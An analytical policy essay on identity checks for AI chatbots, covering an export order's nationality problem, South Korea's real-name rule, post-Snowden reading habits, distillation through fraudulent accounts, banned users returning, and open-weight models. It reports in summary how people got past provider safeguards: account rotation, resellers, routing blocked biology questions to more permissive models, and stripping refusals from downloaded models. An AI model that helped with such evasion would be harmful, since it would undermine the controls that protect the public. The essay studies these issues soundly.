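Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had been checking some users' documents since April, but the great majority had never shown one.

It also could not have worked out nationality from the details it did have. A French engineer living in Boston probably has an American phone number, bank card and IP address, while an American student in Lyon may have French ones. Blocking foreign IP addresses would have let the engineer in and shut out the student.

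Many of the documents that Anthropic accepts wouldn't have shown whether a user had to be excluded either. A driving licence proves a name and an age, but foreigners can hold American licences. A passport proves one nationality but can't rule out a second. Export rules also usually treat permanent residents as Americans, so a foreign passport alone might not have shown that its holder had to be excluded. Business customers were even harder to check, because an American company can have foreign employees.

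If Anthropic had asked every user for a passport, it would have had many hard cases to deal with later, even though it estimated in June that a check typically took less than five minutes. If 100 million people had tried and the system had wrongly rejected 1% of them because of a blurred photo or a technical fault, a million legitimate users would have needed help from Anthropic's staff. Many others own no passport, and some would have refused to show one to use a chatbot.

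Sorting people by nationality became possible where the numbers were small. The second letter could list trusted partners because Anthropic already knew which organisations used Mythos 5, and those organisations knew whom they employed. A website that lets strangers sign up in a minute lacks the kind of proof of identity that employers collect over months of hiring and payroll.

The dispute ended without anyone solving the nationality problem. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, and applied it to all users of Fable 5, American or not. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, a small inconvenience for everyone. But it dealt with the behaviour that had worried the government, whereas a passport check would not have stopped Americans from misusing the model.

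The order may still lead to more identity checks. Companies now have to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If the government issued a similar order, a provider that had already recorded its users' nationalities could keep serving its American customers. That would give providers a commercial reason to collect passport details from people who have done nothing suspicious.

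### The case for checking

The most practical argument for verified accounts is that they would help a provider catch people who come back after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. However, the provider has to check everyone who opens an account, because a banned user will otherwise choose a form of access that requires no check.

Supporters also expect people to behave better when their names are tied to their questions. This is plausible for someone casually considering an attack, but much less so for an attacker who expects to die.

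The strongest argument for identity checks is probably that they allow wider access for experts. Without a way to tell a hospital's security team from a criminal, a company has to give both the same answers, which will be either too restrictive for the hospital or too permissive for the criminal. The growth of the Mythos programme suggests that vetting can ease this problem. Vetting works partly because applicants benefit from identifying themselves, and partly because the company checks their work as well as their identity.

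### Leaks, exclusion and government access

Stored identity documents can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an intruder had compromised a customer-service contractor and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. OpenAI's age checks and Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts likewise lead people to submit a document to correct a company's guess. South Korea had a far larger breach while its real-name law was in force.

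Anthropic's arrangement with Persona offers some protection. Persona holds the images of faces and passports while Anthropic holds the conversations, so a thief who broke into only one company would not get both. Tor divides a record among its relays in a similar way, but the important difference is that Anthropic can combine the two parts whenever it needs to. The Discord case shows that the contractor may be the less secure of the two companies.

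Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Both companies require a physical document and refuse digital driving licences, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, *[Help] “Organization could not be verified”*, a customer paying $200 complained that his passport, driving licence and national ID had all failed. He had emailed a picture of his passport to customer support and got no reply. Another user warned people not to email their IDs to support, because Persona, not the support staff, handled the checks.

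Approved users can also lose access because of a mistake. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts it affected. According to OpenAI, it apologised and invited those users to apply again, without promising to restore their access. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. This has little effect on people for now, because those who fail can still use the ordinary service. The effect would be much greater if every chatbot required an identity document.

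Governments gain the most from a confirmed name, because an investigator who gets it from the provider no longer has to trace a phone number or card payment through another company. The provider can't make it easier for a detective to find a poisoner without also making it easier for an official to find a critic.

Officials don't always have to ask a company who its users are. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", so officials learn who has applied. On the day of the second export letter, another AI developer announced that it was giving its new models first to a group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, Mayer Brown notes. These were security organisations, many of which work with governments anyway. The practice would be more troubling if it spread to people asking about medicine or politics.

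### Age laws and the records they create

Laws meant to protect children could make identity checks common even for people who never ask for anything sensitive. McConvey (2026) reports in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* that California passed a group of laws in 2026 that extend age checks to AI chatbots.

An age check doesn't have to identify the user, because the company only needs to know whether they are an adult. It could estimate age from a selfie without learning a name, or check a document, record the result and delete the image. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), OpenAI was using a contractor, Yoti, in October 2025, which could ask for a photo or an ID and promised to delete the data immediately after the check.

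The Center was more worried about smaller companies, which attract less attention from regulators and need money more. It noted that Character.AI, a popular service for chatting with invented characters, reserved the right to share users' data with advertising partners. Europe's data protection authorities want age checks to be as unintrusive as possible, while critics say Texas requires more data than its age laws need. If a law demands proof of age but doesn't require companies to delete it, a company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers could end up keeping copies of all its adult users' passports.

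## South Korea's real-name rule and reading habits after the Snowden disclosures

Two cases give some evidence of whether people behave differently online when their activity can be linked to their names. From 2007 to 2012, South Korea made its largest websites verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. Abuse fell modestly at best, and during those years hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures made people more aware that the US government might be watching what they did online. Afterwards, people seem to have read less about terrorism and searched less for sensitive subjects, though the size of the fall is disputed. Neither case shows that the people who changed their behavior were dangerous.

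### What Korean websites had to check

South Korean politicians blamed anonymity for a series of cruel episodes online. In one, a witness posted photographs of a subway passenger who had refused to clean up after her dog, and she became notorious within days. People also attributed a run of celebrity suicides to malicious comments, according to Lee (2012), in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*.

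The rule took effect in July 2007. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of the 2012 judgment, describes how it worked. Before posting, a user typically gave their name and resident registration number, the national identity number. The website usually had a credit-rating agency confirm them. The user could then comment under a nickname, but the website could find out who they were.

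The website had to keep the identity record until six months after the comment was removed. If nobody deleted the comment, the website might have to keep the record forever. A website that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $30,000.

At first the rule covered portals and user-content sites with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government extended it to any site with more than 100,000 daily users, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks. It also exempted people who only read, although the wording of the law seemed to include them.

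### Whether abuse fell

Early evidence suggested that the rule did little to curb abuse. The government had persuaded Naver and Daum, the country's two leading portals, to start applying it on 1 July 2007 as a trial. That month the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan, and Kim (2007) reported in *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* that commenters called for the hostages' execution. This proves little, because nobody knows how many people would have posted such comments without the check. But the regulator later found that the policy had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). The reduction is small whether the figure means 0.9% of malicious comments or 0.9 percentage points of all comments. An early legal assessment, *Identifying the Problem* (2009), also judged the rule relatively ineffective against online libel.

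The most detailed study found a larger effect. For *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim collected about two million posts from the politics forum of a major portal, where people used nicknames, and searched them for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, such as a vulgar nickname for the president. They compared the periods before and after the rule took effect with the same periods in 2006, when there was no such rule.

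| Share of posts on the portal's forum | Before, 2007 | After, 2007 | Before, 2006 | After, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words, 60 days each side | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Slanderous expressions, six months each side | 29.3% | 22.3% | 28.6% | 32.0% |

The second forum in the study belonged to a newspaper that already displayed commenters' real names. It had about 5,300 posts a month, and a smaller share of them were slanderous than on the portal. The rule made little difference there. This fits the idea that identification had restrained people on the portal, though the newspaper may have attracted politer readers.

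The six-month figures are weaker evidence of the rule's effect than they seem. Monthly posts on the portal's forum more than doubled after the rule began, from about 18,300 to 44,500, probably because South Korea was about to elect a president. Posts containing swear words rose from 1,025 a month to 1,351, but their share fell because other posts increased faster. The 60-day figures are better evidence, since the number of posts with swear words fell by 30% while the total fell by only about 10%.

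It isn't clear that anyone became more polite. Of 199 people who had sworn on the forum in the month before the rule, 32% swore again in the following month. In 2006, without the rule, the figure was 30% of 378 people. Cho and Kim write in their abstract that frequent posters improved, but their analysis of individuals suggests that occasional posters improved and frequent ones got worse. That analysis compares each group in 2007 with all the users from 2006, so the difference may arise partly because people who post more have more chances to swear.

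Some people may have left instead. Of those who posted on the portal's forum in the month before the rule, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% in 2006. The total number of people posting hardly changed in the first 60 days, so newcomers must have replaced many of those who didn't post again.

Most large Korean websites were already checking identities at sign-up before the rule took effect, so existing members didn't have to do anything new. If they wrote more carefully, the reason may have been publicity about the rule and the threat of prosecution for online libel, which carried a sentence of up to three years in prison.

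### The 2011 breach and the move to foreign websites

In July 2011 hackers broke into the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld and stole the data of about 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) called it the country's worst online security breach and reported that the government planned to abandon the real-name rule. The stolen data reportedly included names, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers, though some may have been encrypted. In *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users*, the privacy lawyer Daniel Cooper argued that the rule had made the breach worse.

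That is probably right, but the law isn't solely to blame, because many websites had collected identity numbers before it required them to. It contributed mainly by making websites keep the records. Otherwise, a website could have checked a number once and deleted it.

The rule also gave foreign companies an advantage. YouTube avoided it in 2009 by disabling uploads for anyone whose country setting was Korea, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023). The Constitutional Court later concluded that the rule had driven Korean users to overseas websites, and that many people now preferred social networks, which were exempt. The judgment gives no figures for these shifts, so it is unclear how much of the abuse moved too. A fall in swearing on one portal could simply mean that the same people were swearing elsewhere.

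### Why the court struck the rule down

Three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites challenged the rule, as did an online newspaper. The court's eight judges unanimously ruled in their favour on 23 August 2012.

The judges accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identification could in principle help. But they thought the government had less intrusive ways to prevent it. Police could often trace a post through an IP address, websites could take the post down, and the victim could sue. A culprit might avoid being traced by using somebody else's computer, but the real-name rule had a similar weakness, since a culprit might give somebody else's name and number.

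The judges also objected that the rule applied to everyone all year round, whatever they wrote, and so treated citizens as potential wrongdoers. People who weren't sure what they could legally say might decide to say nothing. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number couldn't post on sites that relied on the usual identity check. The judges might have accepted some of these drawbacks if the rule had worked, but the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts.

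In 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down a similar real-name rule for comments about parties and candidates on news sites during election campaigns, in *공직선거법 제82조의6 제1항 등 위헌확인 등* (2021). But the next year it upheld identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

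The part of the 2012 judgment most relevant to dangerous information concerns people who read but never post. The judges criticised the law's wording for covering these readers, who "are not in a position to commit wrongful act" against anyone by reading. American librarians had relied on much the same principle when they refused to name people who had borrowed books about explosives.

### Wikipedia after June 2013

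Snowden's disclosures affected readers even though Wikipedia added no identity check and the surveillance was already under way. Any sudden change in reading habits would therefore have come from what people believed about the records of their reading.

*Chilling Effects*, by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined whether Wikipedia reading habits changed after the Snowden disclosures. It covered 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures than before.

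Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, because a simple average can mislead if traffic was already changing. The gap between the lines showed an immediate fall of more than 30%. But one article, on the Palestinian group Hamas, distorted the totals by drawing 1.2 million views during the Gaza war in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25%, and traffic went from growing by about 41,000 views a month to shrinking by about 26,000.

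Penney also surveyed 415 people about how sensitive each subject was, and compared the 30 articles that raised the most concern with groups of articles that were not expected to raise any.

| English Wikipedia articles | Estimated immediate fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, without Hamas (47 articles) | Just under 25% |
| Most sensitive terrorism articles (30) | 26% |
| Domestic security | 19%, not statistically significant |
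| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2%, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Since traffic to the whole site fell by 15%, Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the fall in terrorism articles to fear of surveillance. The comparison with security articles is less clear, because their traffic fell by 19%, not far from the 26% fall for the most sensitive articles. When he corrected for the tendency of one month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the falls were 7% for security articles and 25% for the most sensitive ones, so the result depends a good deal on the statistical method.

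The study became evidence in a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, against the National Security Agency. The Justice Department hired a statistician to rebut it. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly traffic before May 2013, so the disclosures couldn't have started their decline. Traffic to the four most popular articles, which were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, rose and fell erratically. He also argued that Penney had assumed a single break in June 2013 instead of using the data to find when traffic changed.

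Penney (2019), in *Second Penney Declaration*, replied that most studies of this kind use combined data, and that Salzberg had plotted all 48 articles on a scale so large that most of the lines were invisible. Penney also has a point about the peaks, because an article can have its busiest month in 2012 due to a news story and still lose nervous readers a year later. But Salzberg's objection to the assumed break is strong. He noted that traffic had also dipped in the summer of 2012, before the Snowden disclosures, so some of the fall in June 2013 may have been seasonal.

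Salzberg's evidence was stronger against the claim that the effect lasted. He added traffic data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before the disclosures. On this evidence, some readers probably did avoid the articles for a while, but traffic likely fell by closer to 10% than 30%, and there is little reason to think the drop was permanent. Wikimedia's lawsuit against the NSA ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

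### Google searches for sensitive terms

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already looked for a similar effect in Google searches. They followed 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was, including whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government or a friend. Popular search terms served as a rough comparison group.

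After the disclosures, people searched less for terms that seemed likely to get them in trouble with the government. Penney puts the drop at 5%, while one version of Marthews and Tucker's paper reports roughly 10% for the riskiest terms. Americans searched less for terms such as "nerve agent" but not for personally embarrassing ones such as "gender reassignment", Priceonomics reported. People in the other countries searched less for both kinds, including "anthrax" and "eating disorder", Tucker explained in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

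The data came from Google Trends, which doesn't publish the number of searches but scores each term from 0 to 100 based on its share of all searches in a place and period. A falling score can therefore mean that fewer people searched for anthrax or that more people searched for something else. Comparing it with other terms helps, but every Google user could have heard the news, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. Some people may also have used another search engine instead. Tucker acknowledged that the data couldn't show whether users outside the United States had done so.

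Attempts to find the effect elsewhere have had mixed results. Penney describes a study by Sören Preibusch, who examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and Tor use between May 2013 and January 2014. People took more care of their privacy after the disclosures, but the change "faded quickly". Bing's users may not be typical, and anyone worried enough to stop using search engines run by big American companies would have dropped out of his data.

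In March 2012 Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services, which may be a closer parallel to a chatbot account than government surveillance is. For a month or two afterward, searches for sensitive subjects fell by an estimated 3 to 7% relative to ordinary searches, with the largest fall in searches about health.

### What carries over to chatbots

The Korean results transfer poorly to chatbots. An insulting comment harms its target as soon as people read it, and the commenter could go to prison for it, so a verified name made it riskier to post the kind of comment the law was meant to stop. Someone who asks a chatbot about poisons has no audience to impress, usually commits no crime, and doesn't hurt anyone unless somebody acts on the answer.

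A person planning a murder might well avoid a chatbot that required their passport, but would also have more reason than most people to look for the same information elsewhere. The Korean rule is better evidence about this kind of switching, since users could move to websites the rule didn't cover and still do what they wanted.

Asking a chatbot a question is closer to reading an encyclopaedia article than to posting a comment, because chatbot users and readers are both privately trying to find something out. Chatbot users also reveal more than readers do, so fear of being watched could affect them more. But the effect could also be smaller, because people worried about the NSA had seen months of alarming headlines, while most people who open a chatbot account get only a privacy policy that they don't read. They may hold back only when something reminds them that their questions are recorded,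 such as a request for a passport or news that a company has reported a user to the police.

Even a large fall in sensitive questions wouldn't show that an identity check had reduced danger. Suppose a million people read about terrorism in a month and 100 of them mean harm. If readership falls by 10%, 100,000 people have stopped reading, and the total would look almost the same whether they included all 100 dangerous readers or none.

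The people who stopped reading in 2013 were therefore probably almost all harmless, such as students, worried travellers and people trying to follow the news. With chatbots, the people who stop asking could include the worried dog owner, who can ask a vet instead. But someone too embarrassed to ask a doctor about an addiction may have nobody else to ask.

Chatbot companies could learn more than Penney or Marthews and Tucker could. They could compare what people asked before and after an identity check, and count how many abandoned their accounts when asked for a document. They could also check whether the people who left had been asking about weapons or about their health, though they would not know where those people went next.

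## False accounts and downloadable models

People who don't want to show a chatbot company their passport can try an account in another name, or switch to a service that doesn't ask. In 2026 Anthropic found rival developers using thousands of false accounts at once. The best downloadable models that year were only months behind the best hosted ones. An identity check can therefore cause *displacement*, in which unwanted use moves from a controlled service to a less controlled one. How much misuse a check prevents depends mainly on how many of the people it drives away find equally good help elsewhere, and nobody seems to have measured that.

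### Accounts by the thousand

The biggest known users of false accounts are companies that want to copy a chatbot. They use *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Copying a rival's model this way takes a huge number of answers, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so Chinese developers who wanted Claude's answers needed accounts that hid who was using them.

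DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reported.

The copying continued despite the publicity. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, gave larger totals.

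| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

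Anthropic compiled these figures itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and the copying gives it a convenient argument for them. But it traced some of the February accounts to named researchers, and OpenAI had made a similar complaint.

The largest campaign took place after Anthropic began checking some users' identity documents in April. This doesn't show that the checks are ineffective when applied, because Anthropic checks only some accounts, such as those with signs of resale or of use from a country where Claude isn't available. Bans alone achieved little against an operation with spare accounts. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

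Anthropic has since had more success by making each account less useful to copiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. Most of the defences in the September report don't require anyone's name. Anthropic links suspicious accounts to a single organisation and bans them together, blocks requests that look like copying, and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

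### What happens to the questions

Most of these accounts belonged to proxy services that resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. People who use a reseller to ask a question without showing a passport may get much less protection than they would from Duck.ai, even if the reseller seems cheaper. Resellers often save their customers' conversations without telling them, and the Chinese developer SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had collected them this way. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' questions to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords.

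Switching to another company's chatbot to keep questions away from American companies can also fail. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was connected to the Chinese military, had asked Kimi to analyse camera footage of a person under surveillance.

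### Banned users who return

Copying a model takes thousands of accounts, but a person planning a crime needs only one, or a replacement if the company bans it. OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Anthropic's September report describes several people who were better prepared.

A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake political news. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a system to recognise the way he worked, because it expected him to come back.

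Another operator ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some of the scientists were altering viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The operator also responded to the ban by changing the platform so that more permissive models answered biology questions Claude would probably refuse.

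Some attackers don't open an account. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and media with the help of stolen *API keys*, the codes that developers' software uses to reach a model. Anthropic's records for that month would have pointed to the customers whose keys the activist had taken, so checking those customers' passports would not have identified the activist.

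People who use false accounts can still reveal who they are. Operators working for Iranian state propaganda bodies registered with foreign phone numbers, then repeatedly told Claude which institution they worked for. The Maine suspect who used Tor to stay anonymous similarly revealed identifying information to an undercover agent.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how often banned users return. A threat report is also unlikely to include people who gave up after their first ban, or who came back and were careful enough to avoid notice.

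### Who can bear the cost

An identity check makes each false account more expensive, because somebody has to supply a document and a matching face, and do it again after a ban. If a usable identity cost $50, for example, replacing 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million, or about four cents for each of the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter. Alibaba could easily pay that. Finding 25,000 people who will lend their faces and keep quiet may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

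*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers specify which attackers they are considering before they test a model. It describes attackers by their technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state agency or a large company has plenty of all six and can treat identity checks as an expense. Established criminals may be able to do the same. One Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies already had a stock of identity-verified accounts for financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

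A lone beginner has few of these resources but may not need them. He can pass an identity check with his own driving licence, though he gives up his anonymity by doing so. Checks are probably hardest on small operators who need many accounts and have little money, like the man in Bangladesh. At $50 each, his 29 accounts would have cost $1,450, and he would have had to pay again after every round of bans.

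### Why a downloaded model keeps no record with a provider

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which software uses to turn a prompt into an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own computers, so every question has to go through those computers, where the company can log it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model at home.

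If the woman with the dog ran a downloaded model on her own computer, her question about slug bait would stay there, and she could ask it with the internet disconnected. No company would receive the question, so police would have no company to serve with a warrant, no reviewer would read it, and there would be no account to ban. Running a model this way also suits a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company.

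Once a model is released, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded or make everyone who has one accept monitoring, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out in July 2026. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but users can often undo that training. AISI tested two leading open-weight models and found that their safeguards were barely an obstacle.

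### How far behind the best downloadable models are

Researchers usually express the gap in months, by finding the earlier hosted model that an open-weight model matches.

| Source and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
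| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the open-weight models were catching up. Its newer figures compare GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with hosted models released up to February 2026, so they don't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two hosted models in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. The October figure in *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, is based on GLM's next version, 5.3. Epoch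 AI put the average lag in general ability at four months.

The private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, probably give the fairer comparison. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look better than it is.

The gap also depends on the subject, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. According to Zhang, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model in August 2025 on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. A misuser with questions like those would have lost almost nothing by switching to the open-weight model.

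A model that is half a year behind the best models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### The hardware

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end consumer graphics card typically has 24 to 32. Running Kimi K3 at a useful speed therefore takes a server full of specialised chips, which most people would have to rent.

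In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less. Someone with a gaming computer is therefore perhaps a year behind the best models, while someone who can pay for a server is closer to six months behind.

Most people who use the large open-weight models pay a company to run them, because it is easier and often cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. But customers who pay those prices are using a hosted service, and the company that runs it can log their questions and close their accounts.

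### The traces that remain

A person who runs a model privately still leaves some evidence. The website that supplies the model can record the IP address and time of the download, which shows that somebody obtained the model but not what they asked it. A company that rents out computers usually knows who paid and when the machine was running, but it has no particular reason to record what a customer's own software does.

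The user's device may hold more evidence. The model is conspicuously large, and the program that runs it may save conversations, though the owner can delete or encrypt them. If the Las Vegas attacker had used a local model, police could still have found saved chats on the attacker's devices. Purchases may be the most important evidence, because a poisoner has to obtain the poison.

Investigators can use all these traces once they have a suspect. But OpenAI's automated system alerted people to the Florida analyst's threats before he acted, which none of these traces would have done. When someone misusing a hosted chatbot switches to a private model, investigators mainly lose the chance of an early warning.

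### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people are misusing a hosted chatbot, and the company catches 5% of them, or 50, in time to prevent harm. It then introduces an identity check, and 40% of the misusers, or 400, leave. Of those who leave, 90% find equal help elsewhere and 40 people don't. The company catches 8% of the 600 who stay, or 48, because it can now recognise them when they return after a ban. Adding the 40 who left and didn't find equal help, the total stopped rises from 50 to 88.

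The result changes a great deal with the share of leavers who find equal help.

| Leavers who find equal help | Leavers stopped | Caught among those who stay | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 48 | 248 |
| 90% | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| 95% | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 100% | 0 | 48 | 48 |

If all 400 people who leave find equal help elsewhere, the company stops 48 people, two fewer than before the check. It catches a larger share of the misusers it can see, but it can now see only 600. The check breaks even if two of those who leave fail to find equal help.

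That threshold is low because the check raises the detection rate from 5% to 8%. If the company still caught only 5% of those who stayed, it would catch 30 people, and 20 of the leavers would have to fail to make up the difference. In general, a check that doesn't improve detection helps only if leavers fail to find equal help more often than the company would have caught them. Such a check is therefore more likely to reduce the number of people stopped if the company is already good at catching misusers. If a company caught 30% both before and after the check, the number stopped would fall from 300 to 220, because it would catch 180 of those who stayed and only 40 of the leavers would fail.

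Counting those 40 as stopped is generous, because they may have settled for a weaker model or a book, which could still be enough. The example also leaves out harmless users. If the chatbot had a million of them and the check drove away 2%, 20,000 people would lose the service so that the company could stop 38 more misusers.

### How little anyone knows about the leavers

The uplift trials mostly compared chatbots with web search, but this calculation requires comparing a hosted chatbot with whatever a person would use instead. Reflection's small trial of its own model against Kimi K3 came closer, though both were open-weight models. Even a good trial couldn't show how many people would look for a substitute.

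Anthropic's cases show that a substitute isn't always as good as the model it replaces. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu used two of Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that these models gave the researcher only limited help. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Filters caused both moves, not identity checks, but the cases suggest that people who lose access to the best model may have to accept a worse one.

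The answer also depends on what the user asks. Nearly everyone who left with a question about slug bait would find equally good help from a small model on a laptop or a leaflet at the vet's. For someone trying to find an unknown flaw in well-protected software, six months of progress in models could decide whether the attempt works.

### Whether a delay is worth having

Opponents of identity checks can argue that a determined attacker can download an open-weight model comparable to last spring's best hosted one, remove its refusals and ask it anything, while everyone else has to show identification. Policy has not closed this gap. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

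Restricting the downloads instead would also have drawbacks. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a distributor of open-weight models, says his staff used GLM-5.2 to help defend the company during a security breach. He argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, considers that overstated and thinks developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

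One argument for checks is that open-weight models take months to match the best hosted ones. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. This is a good reason to control access to the newest models, provided defenders use the time. It does little to justify checking everyone who uses an older or weaker model, since anyone can already download an equivalent.

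The other benefit is friction, because finding a suitable model, getting it to run and judging its answers all take effort. In the RAND trial of simulated cyberattacks, beginners seemed to gain from AI partly because it kept them from giving up. Some dangerous people also make no effort to hide. The Florida analyst typed his threats into ChatGPT, under an account that led police to him, when capable open-weight models were already free to download. But OpenAI hadn't asked him for a passport, so his case doesn't show whether a check would have sent him to one of those models or deterred him.
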